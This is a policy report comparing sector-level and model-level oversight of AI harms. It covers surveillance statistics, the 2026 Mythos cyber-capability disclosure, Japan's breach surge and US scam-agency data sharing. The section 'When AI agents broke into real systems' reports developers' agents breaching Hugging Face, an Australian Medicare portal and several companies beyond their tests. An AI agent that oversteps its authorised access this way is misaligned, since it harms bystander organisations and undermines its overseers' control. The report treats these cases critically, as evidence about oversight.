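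In *Optimizing Use of Multistream Influenza Sentinel Surveillance Data*, Lau, Cowling and colleagues (2008) compared several ways of detecting the start of the flu peak in Hong Kong. They used nine years of reports from private doctors and public clinics in four areas, which made eight streams, and checked the results against laboratory data showing when the peak had really begun. At the same false alarm rate, the combined figures from private doctors detected the peak after an average of 2.41 weeks, and those from public clinics after 1.50. Watching all eight streams separately and waiting for two simultaneous alarms took an average of 1.22 weeks and was more accurate overall than using either set of combined figures.

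That rule would help less in the invented example. If two of the four agencies had to reach 443 reports in the same month, false alarms would be as rare as with the pool, and the chance of noticing the jump would be 27%, which is better than 11% but worse than the pool's 50%. The pool does so well partly because the example assumes identical, independent agencies, which the Hong Kong clinics were not. Nine flu seasons are also a small sample. *Methodological challenges to multivariate syndromic surveillance*, a review of methods for animal diseases, concludes that no method is best for every problem.

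### What a label is worth

Labelling reports can make a new problem easier to detect than pooling them does. Suppose 10 of an agency's usual 400 reports are labelled "synthetic voice". That is 2.5%, close to the share of the FBI's complaints that mention AI. The standard deviation of the labelled count is √10, or about 3.2. If all 30 new reports carry the label, the agency sees a jump of 30 / 3.2, or about 9.5 standard deviations, without needing reports from the other three agencies.

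If only one new report in ten carries the label, neither the agency's count nor the pooled count is likely to raise an alarm. The agency has three extra labelled reports, or 0.95 standard deviations, and the pool has 12 extra on a base of 40, or 1.9 standard deviations.

| What happens in March | One agency sees (standard deviations) | The pool sees (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 extra reports at each agency, no labels | 1.5 | 3.0 |
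| The same, with ordinary swings correlated at 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| All 120 extra reports at one agency, no labels | 6.0 at that agency | 3.0 |
| 30 extra at each agency, all labelled | 9.5 | 19.0 |
| 30 extra at each agency, one in ten labelled | 0.95 | 1.9 |

If fewer than about one in six new reports carries the label, an agency does better to ignore it and count all reports. An agency working alone needs the label on about a third of the new reports to detect a jump of three standard deviations, while the pool needs it on about a sixth. Pooling makes up for some poor labelling, but only if the agencies use the label in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues also say that analysing many incidents together requires a common classification and reporting system.

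PulseNet, a network of US laboratories, helps detect food poisoning outbreaks by comparing the genetic fingerprints of bacteria from patients. In April 2018 it alerted federal epidemiologists to 12 infections with an uncommon type of salmonella in 11 states, according to *Multistate outbreak of Salmonella Mbandaka infections linked to sweetened puffed wheat cereal*. No state could have had more than two of those cases, but the fingerprints gave investigators reason to examine them together.

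The fingerprints can also show that a rise in reports is a false alarm. *PulseNet*, an article about the network, describes how New Jersey received 48 reports of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in June and July 1994, up from four in the same months of 1993. Most of the fingerprints were unique, so a large outbreak was unlikely. Reports had probably risen because more laboratories had started testing for the strain. Banks' reports of cloned voices could similarly rise because more banks had started checking for them.

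A "synthetic voice" label is much less specific than a genetic fingerprint. Even a matching fingerprint does not prove that two patients ate the same food, and one outbreak can involve several strains. Similarly, two recordings from the same voice tool could come from unconnected thieves.

### What a raw count mixes together

The calculations so far assume that 30 extra reports mean 30 extra frauds. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of AI incidents can rise for at least three reasons: people report incidents more readily, people use the systems more, or a larger share of uses causes harm.

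A small change in the share of victims who complain could produce a jump like the one in March. The researchers cite an estimate, based on surveys between 2005 and 2017, that about 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. If that share rose to just under 5.2%, an agency with 400 reports a month would receive 30 more even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

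Public databases of AI incidents have this problem and several others, because they depend heavily on the news. The OECD's monitor, which sorts news articles automatically, may count one event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

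Other researchers give similar warnings about their own data:

- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately;
- *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, says its counts "track who publishes", and one research site is its largest source;
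- *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI, points to two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database: public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists may stop covering incidents that have become routine.

Duplicates also make a count more erratic. If each fraud produced five reports, 400 reports would come from 80 frauds, and the standard deviation would be 45 instead of 20. Real data can be even more erratic. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the variance for incidents with autonomous vehicles and deepfakes was 12 to 14 times the average, whereas the two are equal in the running example.

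If the variance at the four agencies were 12 times the average, the March jump would be 0.4 standard deviations at each agency and 0.9 in the pooled count. The joint body would then have less than a 2% chance of raising an alarm. Complaints to a regulator may be steadier than news stories, which cluster around dramatic events, but a joint body would need several years of monthly counts to find out.

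A supervisor's choices can also affect how many reports it receives. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated an authority that receives more reports about AI than it can process. When it dealt with the highest-priority reports first, it handled serious risks better but tended to neglect problems reported by ordinary users, who could then become less willing to report. If an office set aside reports of odd SIM swaps to work on more serious cases, people might eventually report fewer swaps, even if just as many were happening.

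The same researchers projected that the OECD's monthly count, which peaked at 844 in early 2024, could pass 2,500 by 2030 in the worst case. Such a projection may help estimate an authority's workload, but it is a much weaker guide to how dangerous AI will be, because it extends a raw count.

### Methods borrowed from epidemiology

Epidemiologists also have to work with incomplete reports, and two groups of AI researchers borrowed from their methods in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately. They call a problem "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but each exposure does less harm, "concentrating" if fewer people face a greater risk, and "receding" if neither measure is getting worse. The remaining category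 is "unclassifiable".

Their main example is how chatbots respond to Americans who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that such conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. Someone who counted only the harmful conversations would miss this fall and conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. The problem still needs attention, because more people were at risk in total.

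The researchers give "mitigating" a weight of only 59%, because they applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots and filled gaps with assumptions. They could not classify deepfake investment scams or AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. Attackers do not disclose how many people they target, and failed attempts mostly go unreported, so nobody has a good figure for exposure. The method also compares whole periods, so it could miss a rise that reversed within the year. Its designers say it will not identify new ways AI causes harm.

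Abraham and colleagues instead place each type of incident in one of six phases, from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They tested how well news-based data could identify the phase for autonomous vehicle incidents. California requires companies that test these vehicles to report collisions within ten days, so the researchers could compare the AI Incident Database with a fairly complete official record.

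The two monthly counts were barely correlated, with a coefficient of 0.12. The same rules put both series in the same phase in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that a statistical model should inform a panel of experts, who would use their knowledge of the industry to decide on the phase.

Their deepfake study is more encouraging for early detection. The raw count of incidents surged in 2023, but after the researchers adjusted for public interest and the availability of tools, the main change appeared in March 2022. They estimated availability from how many users had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software. However, they had data up to September 2025, and an analyst in March 2022 would not have known whether the next 42 months would confirm the change.

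Late reports make it harder still to detect a change promptly. If the medical regulator's March reports have not arrived, the joint body has 90 extra reports on a base of 1,200, or 2.6 standard deviations, and its chance of an alarm falls from 50% to 34%. It also has to know that the reports are missing, or its total will look like a sharp fall. Epidemiologists deal with such delays by nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate how many recent cases have yet to be reported.

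None of this is settled practice for AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report drawing on three workshops, describes validated methods and common terms as "nascent". Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance, including on monitoring incidents.

### What each view gains

Labels help the sector view most, because with good ones the financial regulator could notice the March jump without the other three. The label could be "synthetic voice", but a tick box for callers who sounded like someone the victim knew would also pick out a smaller group of reports. The Hong Kong results also suggest that regulators could alert each other only when a count was unusually high, without sharing the reports themselves.

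The case for a joint body is strongest when a change is spread evenly across agencies and nobody has labelled it. But the body should watch each agency's report count as well as the total, and it should know how much the counts normally vary and whether they move together before it chooses a threshold for an alarm. After an alarm, someone still has to read the reports to find out what changed.

Supporters of model-level oversight can point out that a developer's own test would be much clearer. In the invented test of 100 voices, the rise from 4 successful imitations to 70 is about 13 standard deviations. Developers also have exposure figures that outside researchers lack, although they don't have usage figures for downloaded programs. But they can't rely on their own monitoring alone. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported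 38% of incidents.

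## The rise in AI hacking ability in 2026: who noticed first

In the running example, the developer could have found the jump by testing its own model. A real developer, Anthropic, did this in April 2026. It found that an unreleased model was much better at hacking than its predecessors, discussed the model with US officials and kept it from the public. Some months later, Japan and Britain saw a sharp rise in cyberattacks that people linked to AI.

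### What Anthropic disclosed

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another, in video software, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

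Anthropic gave the model to a group of large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before criminals had similar tools, which it expected to happen soon. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to its general ability to write code and reason. Banks, hospitals and telephone networks all depend on software, so this jump in a general-purpose model's ability could affect every sector at once.

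The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. The institute had also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

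The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, since an attacker has to do both. Its researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so there was clearly a jump, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend.

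The researchers were less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Serious recorded flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project already used.

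It is also hard to say when the jump happened. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a notable jump with Opus 4.6 in February. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement. The intervals below start from 7 April because that is when the public and most regulators could first have known.

### How the regulators found out

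| Days after the announcement | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Met the heads of large banks |
| 3 | Bank of Canada | Met the country's major banks and financial firms |
| 8 | UK ministers | Wrote an open letter to business leaders |
| 8 | European Central Bank supervisors | Were gathering information in order to question banks, according to a press report |
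| 14 | Ofcom | Wrote to operators of essential services |
| 37 | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Published advice on AI-powered attacks |
| 38 | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and UK Treasury | Issued a joint statement |

Financial authorities reacted fastest. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, arranged a meeting with bank chief executives at short notice. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of chief executives at five. Anthropic had talked to US officials before the announcement, which is probably why the government could act the same day.

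Other financial officials had less warning. Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington the following week at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Until just over a week before, most had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Instead they talked mostly about Mythos. Some European regulators said they lacked information because they couldn't test the model. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said his agency was "now contemplating what is the right answer".

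Michaud added that the authority had already hired more security specialists after gaining powers over banks' key IT suppliers. European supervisors had worried about cyberattacks for years. They seem to have been prepared for hacking in general but surprised by this jump in AI hacking ability.

Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reports, from a single anonymous source, that European Central Bank supervisors then planned to ask banks how prepared they were. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic, a company he didn't supervise, to brief the Financial Stability Board, a global group of financial regulators that he chairs. The company agreed, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). The briefing was to cover weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, including those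 of firms that Bailey and his colleagues supervised.

In a joint statement on 15 May, Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury wrote that the most advanced models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, and do it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They expected boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix flaws faster and keep track of outside software, including open-source code. They also said that firms that had underinvested in basic security would become increasingly exposed.

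The authorities were reminding firms of existing operational resilience rules and did not mean to introduce new expectations. According to the sector view, this is how a regulator should handle a new technology. But they did not mention any rise in attacks on banks, or anything else firms had reported to them. Three weeks earlier, a group convened by the Bank of England had called the financial sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The two documents are compatible, since a sector can be prepared overall while some of its firms are not, but their tone is noticeably different.

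In telecommunications, Ofcom's letter *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) cited Anthropic's announcement, the AI Security Institute's test and a letter that ministers had sent to businesses the week before. The ministers' letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), warned that models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise. Natalie Black told operators to assess the risk, follow official security guidance and expect Ofcom to ask about their progress. ISPreview, a news site about internet providers, reported that Ofcom had sent two identical letters, one of them to operators of essential services.

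In January the FCC had issued a notice about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The notice cited a fourfold increase in such attacks on communications companies since 2021. This was the closest any of the regulators came to an earlier warning, but the figure came from Cyble, a private security company, and a count of ransomware attacks doesn't show whether AI was involved.

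The ICO might notice a rise in successful hacking through the breach reports it receives. Its *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) lists deepfakes, automated searches for software flaws and several other dangers, but gives no figures from those reports. Most of its advice is about passwords, updates and account access, and the ICO itself wrote that none of this was new.

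Health regulators left the least public evidence of noticing. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, listed papers from as late as June 2026 on its *Cybersecurity* page, but the newest safety alert there was from January 2025 and concerned two makes of patient monitor. The FDA writes these alerts about flaws in particular devices, so a general rise in hacking ability may not belong in them. Older alerts show that in 2015 and 2017 the FDA learned of flaws in infusion pumps and heart devices after independent researchers had published them. In December 2021 it warned manufacturers about a flaw in Log4j, software used in many industries, and told them to coordinate with the national cybersecurity agency. A medical regulator can therefore respond to a problem that also affects other sectors, once somebody has identified it.

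Hospitals and their industry bodies were more visible. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes a hospital technology chief who expected software updates to become almost nightly. *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications*, from Health-ISAC, through which health companies share information about threats, forecast that comparable tools would spread on the internet by the middle or end of 2026. Telephone companies had a similar source of advice, the *CEO Briefing* from GSMA, their international trade association.

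None of these regulators publicly reported a sign of the jump before Anthropic did. They may have held confidential information, but the surprise in Washington suggests they didn't have much. One innocent explanation is that hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos, so there were few or no victims to report anything. Sector regulators can't learn about an ability from incident reports until someone has used it to do harm.

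Ofcom, the ICO and the financial authorities did not mention February's Opus 4.6 in these documents. If that model was also a notable jump, they were probably responding to Anthropic's announcement more than to the trend in what models could do.

### The breach reports in Japan

By autumn the harm was large enough for a sector regulator's own reports to show it. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report breaches within three to five days of discovery. *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026) gives the monthly counts that the government announced on 30 October:

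| Month in 2026 | Reported breaches |
|---|---|
| April to June | Fewer than 200 a month |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
| September | 303 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 |

The total from 1 April was 2,094 reports, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, so April to June must have averaged about 171 a month. The daily rate in early October was about nine times the April to June rate.

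An alarm like the one in the four-agency example might have gone off much earlier. If reports arrive independently, a monthly count that averages 171 has a standard deviation of 13, and the alarm line is at 210, which July's count would just have crossed. If the count is as erratic as the AI incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, with a variance 12 times the average, the alarm line is at 307, and September's count would have fallen just short. So the Commission could have had a statistical warning at the beginning of August or only in October, depending on how much its figures normally vary, and three spring months are too few to show that.

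The rise may also have begun before July. The Commission received 1,256 reports in fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026, or about 105 a month. The spring figures were already about 60% above that average. Monthly figures for early 2026 would show whether reports were climbing before Anthropic's announcement. If they were, the Commission may have had a hint before 7 April, though an increase of that size could have many causes.

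The Commission had not published preliminary figures of this kind before. By the time they appeared, the size of individual leaks had already alarmed people across Japan. Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, reported on 12 October that the ruling party spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space". The next day, News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* reported that more than 68 million personal records had potentially been exposed in two weeks. On 30 October the government promised a package of emergency measures.

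### Whether AI caused the rise

The Japanese figures count all breaches, whether or not the intruders used AI. *Double Trouble* says many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved AI, which is good at probing systems for weaknesses, but gives no number of confirmed cases. News On Japan suggests that AI removed the language barrier that used to make Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* mentions concern that attackers had used AI developed in China. These explanations could all be partly right, but they involve different AI abilities. Better translation would help a hacker write a convincing email to a Japanese employee, even without a jump in AI's ability to find software flaws.

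Some of the rise may also come from counting one attack many times. Many companies use the same cloud services, so an intruder who breaks into one supplier can cause breaches at all its customers. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the Commission received from April to mid-October.

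A private survey by MM Research Institute shows more clearly what changed, because it separates breaches by route. Providers of business services such as email distribution had fewer than ten breaches a month until the summer. The number began rising sharply in October and reached 52 in November, out of 237 total breaches. An official who saw that breakdown could tell other regulators to check the same suppliers, even without proof that AI was involved.

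The Commission's figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so checking whether Japanese banks and telephone companies suffered the same rise would require other data. Japan's increase was so large that the missing sectors hardly mattered for noticing it. They would matter more for a rise of 10%, or for finding out whether attackers had moved from one sector to another.

Britain had better evidence of AI's role than a rise in breaches alone. CyberScoop reported that on 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

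In Britain, the rise began roughly five months after the Mythos announcement, and Japan's surge came nearly six months after it. The centre was describing cheaper tools, so these intervals don't measure how long criminals took to use Mythos itself. A better measure would start from the date when those tools became good enough, but nobody seems to have established it. The timing does fit Health-ISAC's forecast, and Anthropic's less precise one, that similar abilities would soon spread. If cheap tools with abilities like Mythos's were behind the attacks, the April disclosure gave companies and regulators nearly half a year to prepare, a warning they could not have got from counting breaches.

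It is unclear how well they used the time. Many Japanese companies evidently had not fixed their security weaknesses by October, but the British authorities' advice went mainly to British firms, and nobody can tell how many attacks the warnings prevented.

### When AI agents broke into real systems

In a second group of events, the intruders were the developers' own AI agents. Several reached systems outside the tests they were taking part in. These events are a different check on model-level oversight, because a developer had to report its own failure rather than a new model's skill.

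| What happened | How it came to light | Who was told, and how | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July | The EU's AI Office received a report, and OpenAI published a technical account | — |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI discovered it | The Australian government, by email to a general public inbox | A month after the discovery |
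| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment | The public, through the newspaper | Nearly two months |
| Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during security tests | Anthropic disclosed it | The public, in a report by Anthropic | — |

The table draws on Fischer and Presta and on Merken and Scarcella. A dash means neither article gives a delay. Merken and Scarcella also mention other incidents that outside researchers found and attributed to OpenAI-linked agents. Those are allegations, but they show that people other than the developer can sometimes trace an agent.

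Both known delays were long compared with the response in April, when the US Treasury met the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. The Australian government waited a month for an email about its own website because OpenAI wanted to finish its internal investigation first. An investigation can reasonably take a month, but a two-line warning on the first day would have let the people who ran the portal look for other damage and fix the vulnerability.

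The delay mattered, and so did where OpenAI sent the message. Whoever reads a general inbox has to forward the message to someone who understands it, and OpenAI either had no better contact in Australia or didn't use it. The report on Hugging Face did reach an official recipient, the AI Office, which judged it insufficient and opened an inquiry.

An ordinary data breach rule would have required few of these reports, because most of the rogue attacks that Fischer and Presta know of exposed no personal data. A health regulator that relied on breach notices might have learned nothing about the Medicare portal intrusion, even though it showed that an AI agent could get into a government health system by itself.

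Companies may also find it easier to disclose an impressive ability than an embarrassing accident. The Mythos announcement was a serious warning, but it also showed potential customers that Anthropic had an exceptionally capable model. Two weeks later, Deutsche Bank's chief executive said everyone was trying to get access, according to Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026). Disclosing that an AI agent hacked a bystander brings no such benefit. This doesn't mean Anthropic's motives in April were commercial, and the company did publish a report on its own agents' break-ins. But an overseer who judged developers' openness by the Mythos announcement alone would overestimate it.

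The developers' behaviour also improved after the incidents became public. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. It is too early to say whether the next delay will be shorter.

### Why hacking is an easy case

The 2026 record suggests that model-level oversight gives earlier warning than sector-level oversight. A developer knew first, a government institute confirmed the result by testing, and sector regulators passed the warning on. But hacking is unusually easy to test. A model either retrieves the hidden flag or doesn't, and nobody has to get hurt. The AI Security Institute had spent three years building increasingly hard exercises, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. Few other abilities have a similar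 history of testing. It would be much harder to test whether a new chatbot was 30% more likely to encourage a sick person to stop taking medicine.

Security specialists also already had a shared way of recording software flaws, which let Epoch AI compare 21 organisations month by month. Banks have no equivalent list of forged licences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already worked much like a joint reporting body for attacks. It could report both that attacks had risen and that AI was involved, although it published this more than two months after the rise began. Japan's privacy regulator, which had breach reports from some sectors, could show the increase but not the cause.

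There is better evidence that sector regulators can act on a risk like this than that they can notice it. Ofcom took two weeks to write to the companies it oversees, and the financial authorities could rely on existing rules. But none of them has shown how it would have found out before the attacks began if Anthropic had said nothing. The AI Security Institute might have found out, but only if Anthropic had given it the model. Anthropic decided when to speak, what to reveal and which banks could try Mythos first, and another company with the same test results could have decided differently.

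## Whether agencies can share reports, and whether sharing has worked

The Japanese privacy regulator's breach figures left out banks and telephone companies. A joint reporting body would need their reports too, but the agencies that hold them may not be free to share them, or may learn little from sharing. Several systems already pool reports about scams or AI. The test for each is whether it has ever revealed a common cause that its members had missed.

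### What the law stops agencies and firms from sharing

| What the rule protects | Rule | Purpose | Sharing that the law still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports (US) | A bank may not reveal that it has filed one | Suspects should not get a warning, and banks should feel free to report | FinCEN can pass reports to law enforcement and bank supervisors, and banks can share the underlying facts |
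| Patients' records (US) | A clinic may not disclose identifiable health information without permission | Patients should be able to speak openly to doctors | Disclosures for public health, some disclosures to the police, and records without identifying details |
| Trade secrets (EU AI Act) | Authorities must keep business secrets, including source code, confidential | Companies should be able to cooperate without helping competitors | Exchanges between authorities, and warnings |
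| A company's position in court | None against sharing, but a court can usually order a company to produce relevant documents | Both sides in a lawsuit should see the evidence | Anything the company is willing to write down |

In the March case, these rules would let an American bank tell the telephone company that somebody had impersonated a customer by telephone, and ask where the call came from. The bank could not share its suspicious activity report on the emptied savings account, or even admit that the report exists. A cautious lawyer might still tell the bank not to call the telephone company, because the US programme that protects banks from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering is open only to financial firms.

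The clinic has even less to keep confidential, because its useful information is that two callers pretended to be patients, which reveals nothing about anyone's health. Sharing the original records with an analyst would be harder. The standard method for anonymizing US health records removes exact dates and telephone numbers, and the analyst would need both to match the clinic's calls with the bank's.

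The EU's AI Act protects trade secrets, but its confidentiality rules do not affect authorities' right to exchange information and issue warnings, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. For example, an official who learned from a developer's test results that voices had become easy to copy could warn banks without explaining how the model works. However, information that the European AI Office collects when it investigates certain AI systems may be used only for the purposes of the Act, so a financial supervisor might not be able to use it in an ordinary fraud case.

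The fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with, because a company can protect itself by writing less in its reports. The European Commission has tried to reassure developers by making clear in its template for reporting serious incidents with the most powerful models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This offers limited protection, because a plaintiff can still use the facts in a report. Pilots who report to NASA get stronger protection.

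Most of these rules protect names, documents and source code. A weekly count of impersonation complaints contains none of these, so agencies could usually share the figures that a joint body would watch. The rules would obstruct the work that follows an alarm, when someone has to read the individual reports.

### American scam complaints

Complaints from the public are easier to share than banks' reports. The Federal Trade Commission runs the Consumer Sentinel Network, a database of complaints from 46 contributors, including the FBI, that is open to law enforcement agencies. FTC staff look for trends in it and publish warnings. The United States therefore already has something like a joint reporting body for scams. It is a fair test of whether sharing works, because secrecy is not the main obstacle.

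For *Consumer Protection* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at 13 agencies that work against scams. Eight of the agencies take complaints from the public. The agencies sometimes shared complaints or investigated together, but each largely acted alone, and none knew of a government-wide strategy. They had no common definition of a scam and no common total. FBI officials acknowledged that they had no formal mechanism for coordinating overlapping investigations.

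It may seem odd that a government with a shared database can't count scams. The explanation lies mostly in the forms. The FBI's complaint centre has no box in which victims can say that they are reporting a scam, so analysts have to work out the type of crime from each person's account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about financial products, does not require people to say how much they lost. As a result, the available figures differ enormously:

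- the FBI estimated that it received 589,355 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion, and worked this out only because GAO asked;
- the CFPB counted 3,210 complaints in 2023 that might involve scams on payment apps, and had no figure for losses;
- the FTC estimated that consumers lost up to $158.3 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2023, including fraud that nobody reported;
- the Treasury found $200 billion of suspicious activity linked to impersonation in data that banks filed in 2021.

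The FTC's figure is 15 times the FBI's. They measure different things, so both could be right.

This also limits what analysts can learn about AI from Sentinel. Suppose the grandmother in Ohio had complained to the CFPB about her bank and to the FBI about the caller. Sentinel might hold two records of one fraud, with the $9,000 recorded in only one. An analyst could still notice a large rise in total complaints. But she would have to read thousands of accounts to find out that the rise came from callers who sounded like relatives, unless the contributors all asked victims the same question about the caller.

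There seems to be no public case in which Sentinel revealed a cause that its contributors had missed. The FTC warned the public about cloned voices in 2023, but nothing suggests that a pattern in the pooled complaints prompted the warning.

### Why the agencies have not agreed

GAO made 16 recommendations to the FBI, the FTC and the CFPB. It said the three agencies should agree on a definition, record the type of scam, the loss and the payment method consistently, and produce one national estimate. It also said the FBI should lead work on a strategy. In testimony to Congress, also titled *Consumer Protection*, GAO director Seto Bagdoyan (2026) described the agencies' replies.

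The FBI agreed to lead on strategy but rejected the definition and the national estimate. It argued that making estimates would take resources away from disrupting criminals, and that an agency with a statistical or consumer protection role, such as the FTC, would do it better. GAO replied that it had asked the agencies to work together, not for the FBI to do the job alone. The FBI objected to the definition because agencies operate under different laws and it could not make the others adopt one.

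The FTC neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. It had concerns about one possible definition, the Federal Reserve's, which describes a scam as the use of deception or manipulation for financial gain. The FTC has used "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably for decades, and it polices a wider range of conduct than that definition covers. None of the three agencies had belonged to the group that wrote the definition, and GAO said they were free to write another.

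The FTC's concern deserves some weight. It has established ways of tracking complaints, and an agency that redraws its categories can't compare this year with last year to notice a change. But it could keep its old categories and add a shared one. The FBI's argument about resources is weaker here, because investigators also benefit from learning early that a new method is spreading.

Since then the agencies have mostly waited for one another or for Congress. The CFPB said in October 2025 that it would watch what the FBI and FTC did before deciding whether to act. In June 2026 the FBI said it was waiting for legislation on definitions and on a central store of victims' complaints. It had also paused work on the strategy so that it could respond to an executive order. According to GAO, every recommendation on strategy, data, estimates and definitions was still open as of July 2026.

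The order that the FBI cited, the White House's *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), calls for a plan to dismantle the criminal groups behind scam centres and creates an operational cell in the National Coordination Center, where the agencies are supposed to coordinate. In August a second order required the centre to start a programme of cyber operations with private companies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *White House announces new push to combat cybercrime, fraud* (2026). This could improve cooperation considerably, but a cell that plans operations against known gangs may never count what victims report, and GAO says the government still needs a strategy for scams.

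In October 2026, Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee reported that the government also had no unified account of the money it had seized from overseas scam compounds or returned to victims. ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026) gives the agencies' answers. The FBI had returned $336 million to scam victims in 2025. The FTC had returned $1.83 billion to fraud victims in fiscal 2025 but could not say how much of it related to the compounds. The State Department referred the committee to three other departments for details.

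Members of Congress have introduced several bills:

- a U.S. Senate bill, the *National Strategy for Combating Scams Act of 2025*, would require a national strategy;
- Senator Hassan's office has promoted a bill to create ReportScams.gov, a single place to report a scam;
- the TRAPS Act would set up a task force under the Treasury secretary, which CSIS's *Taking on Cyber Scams* considers a possible first step towards bringing the parties together;
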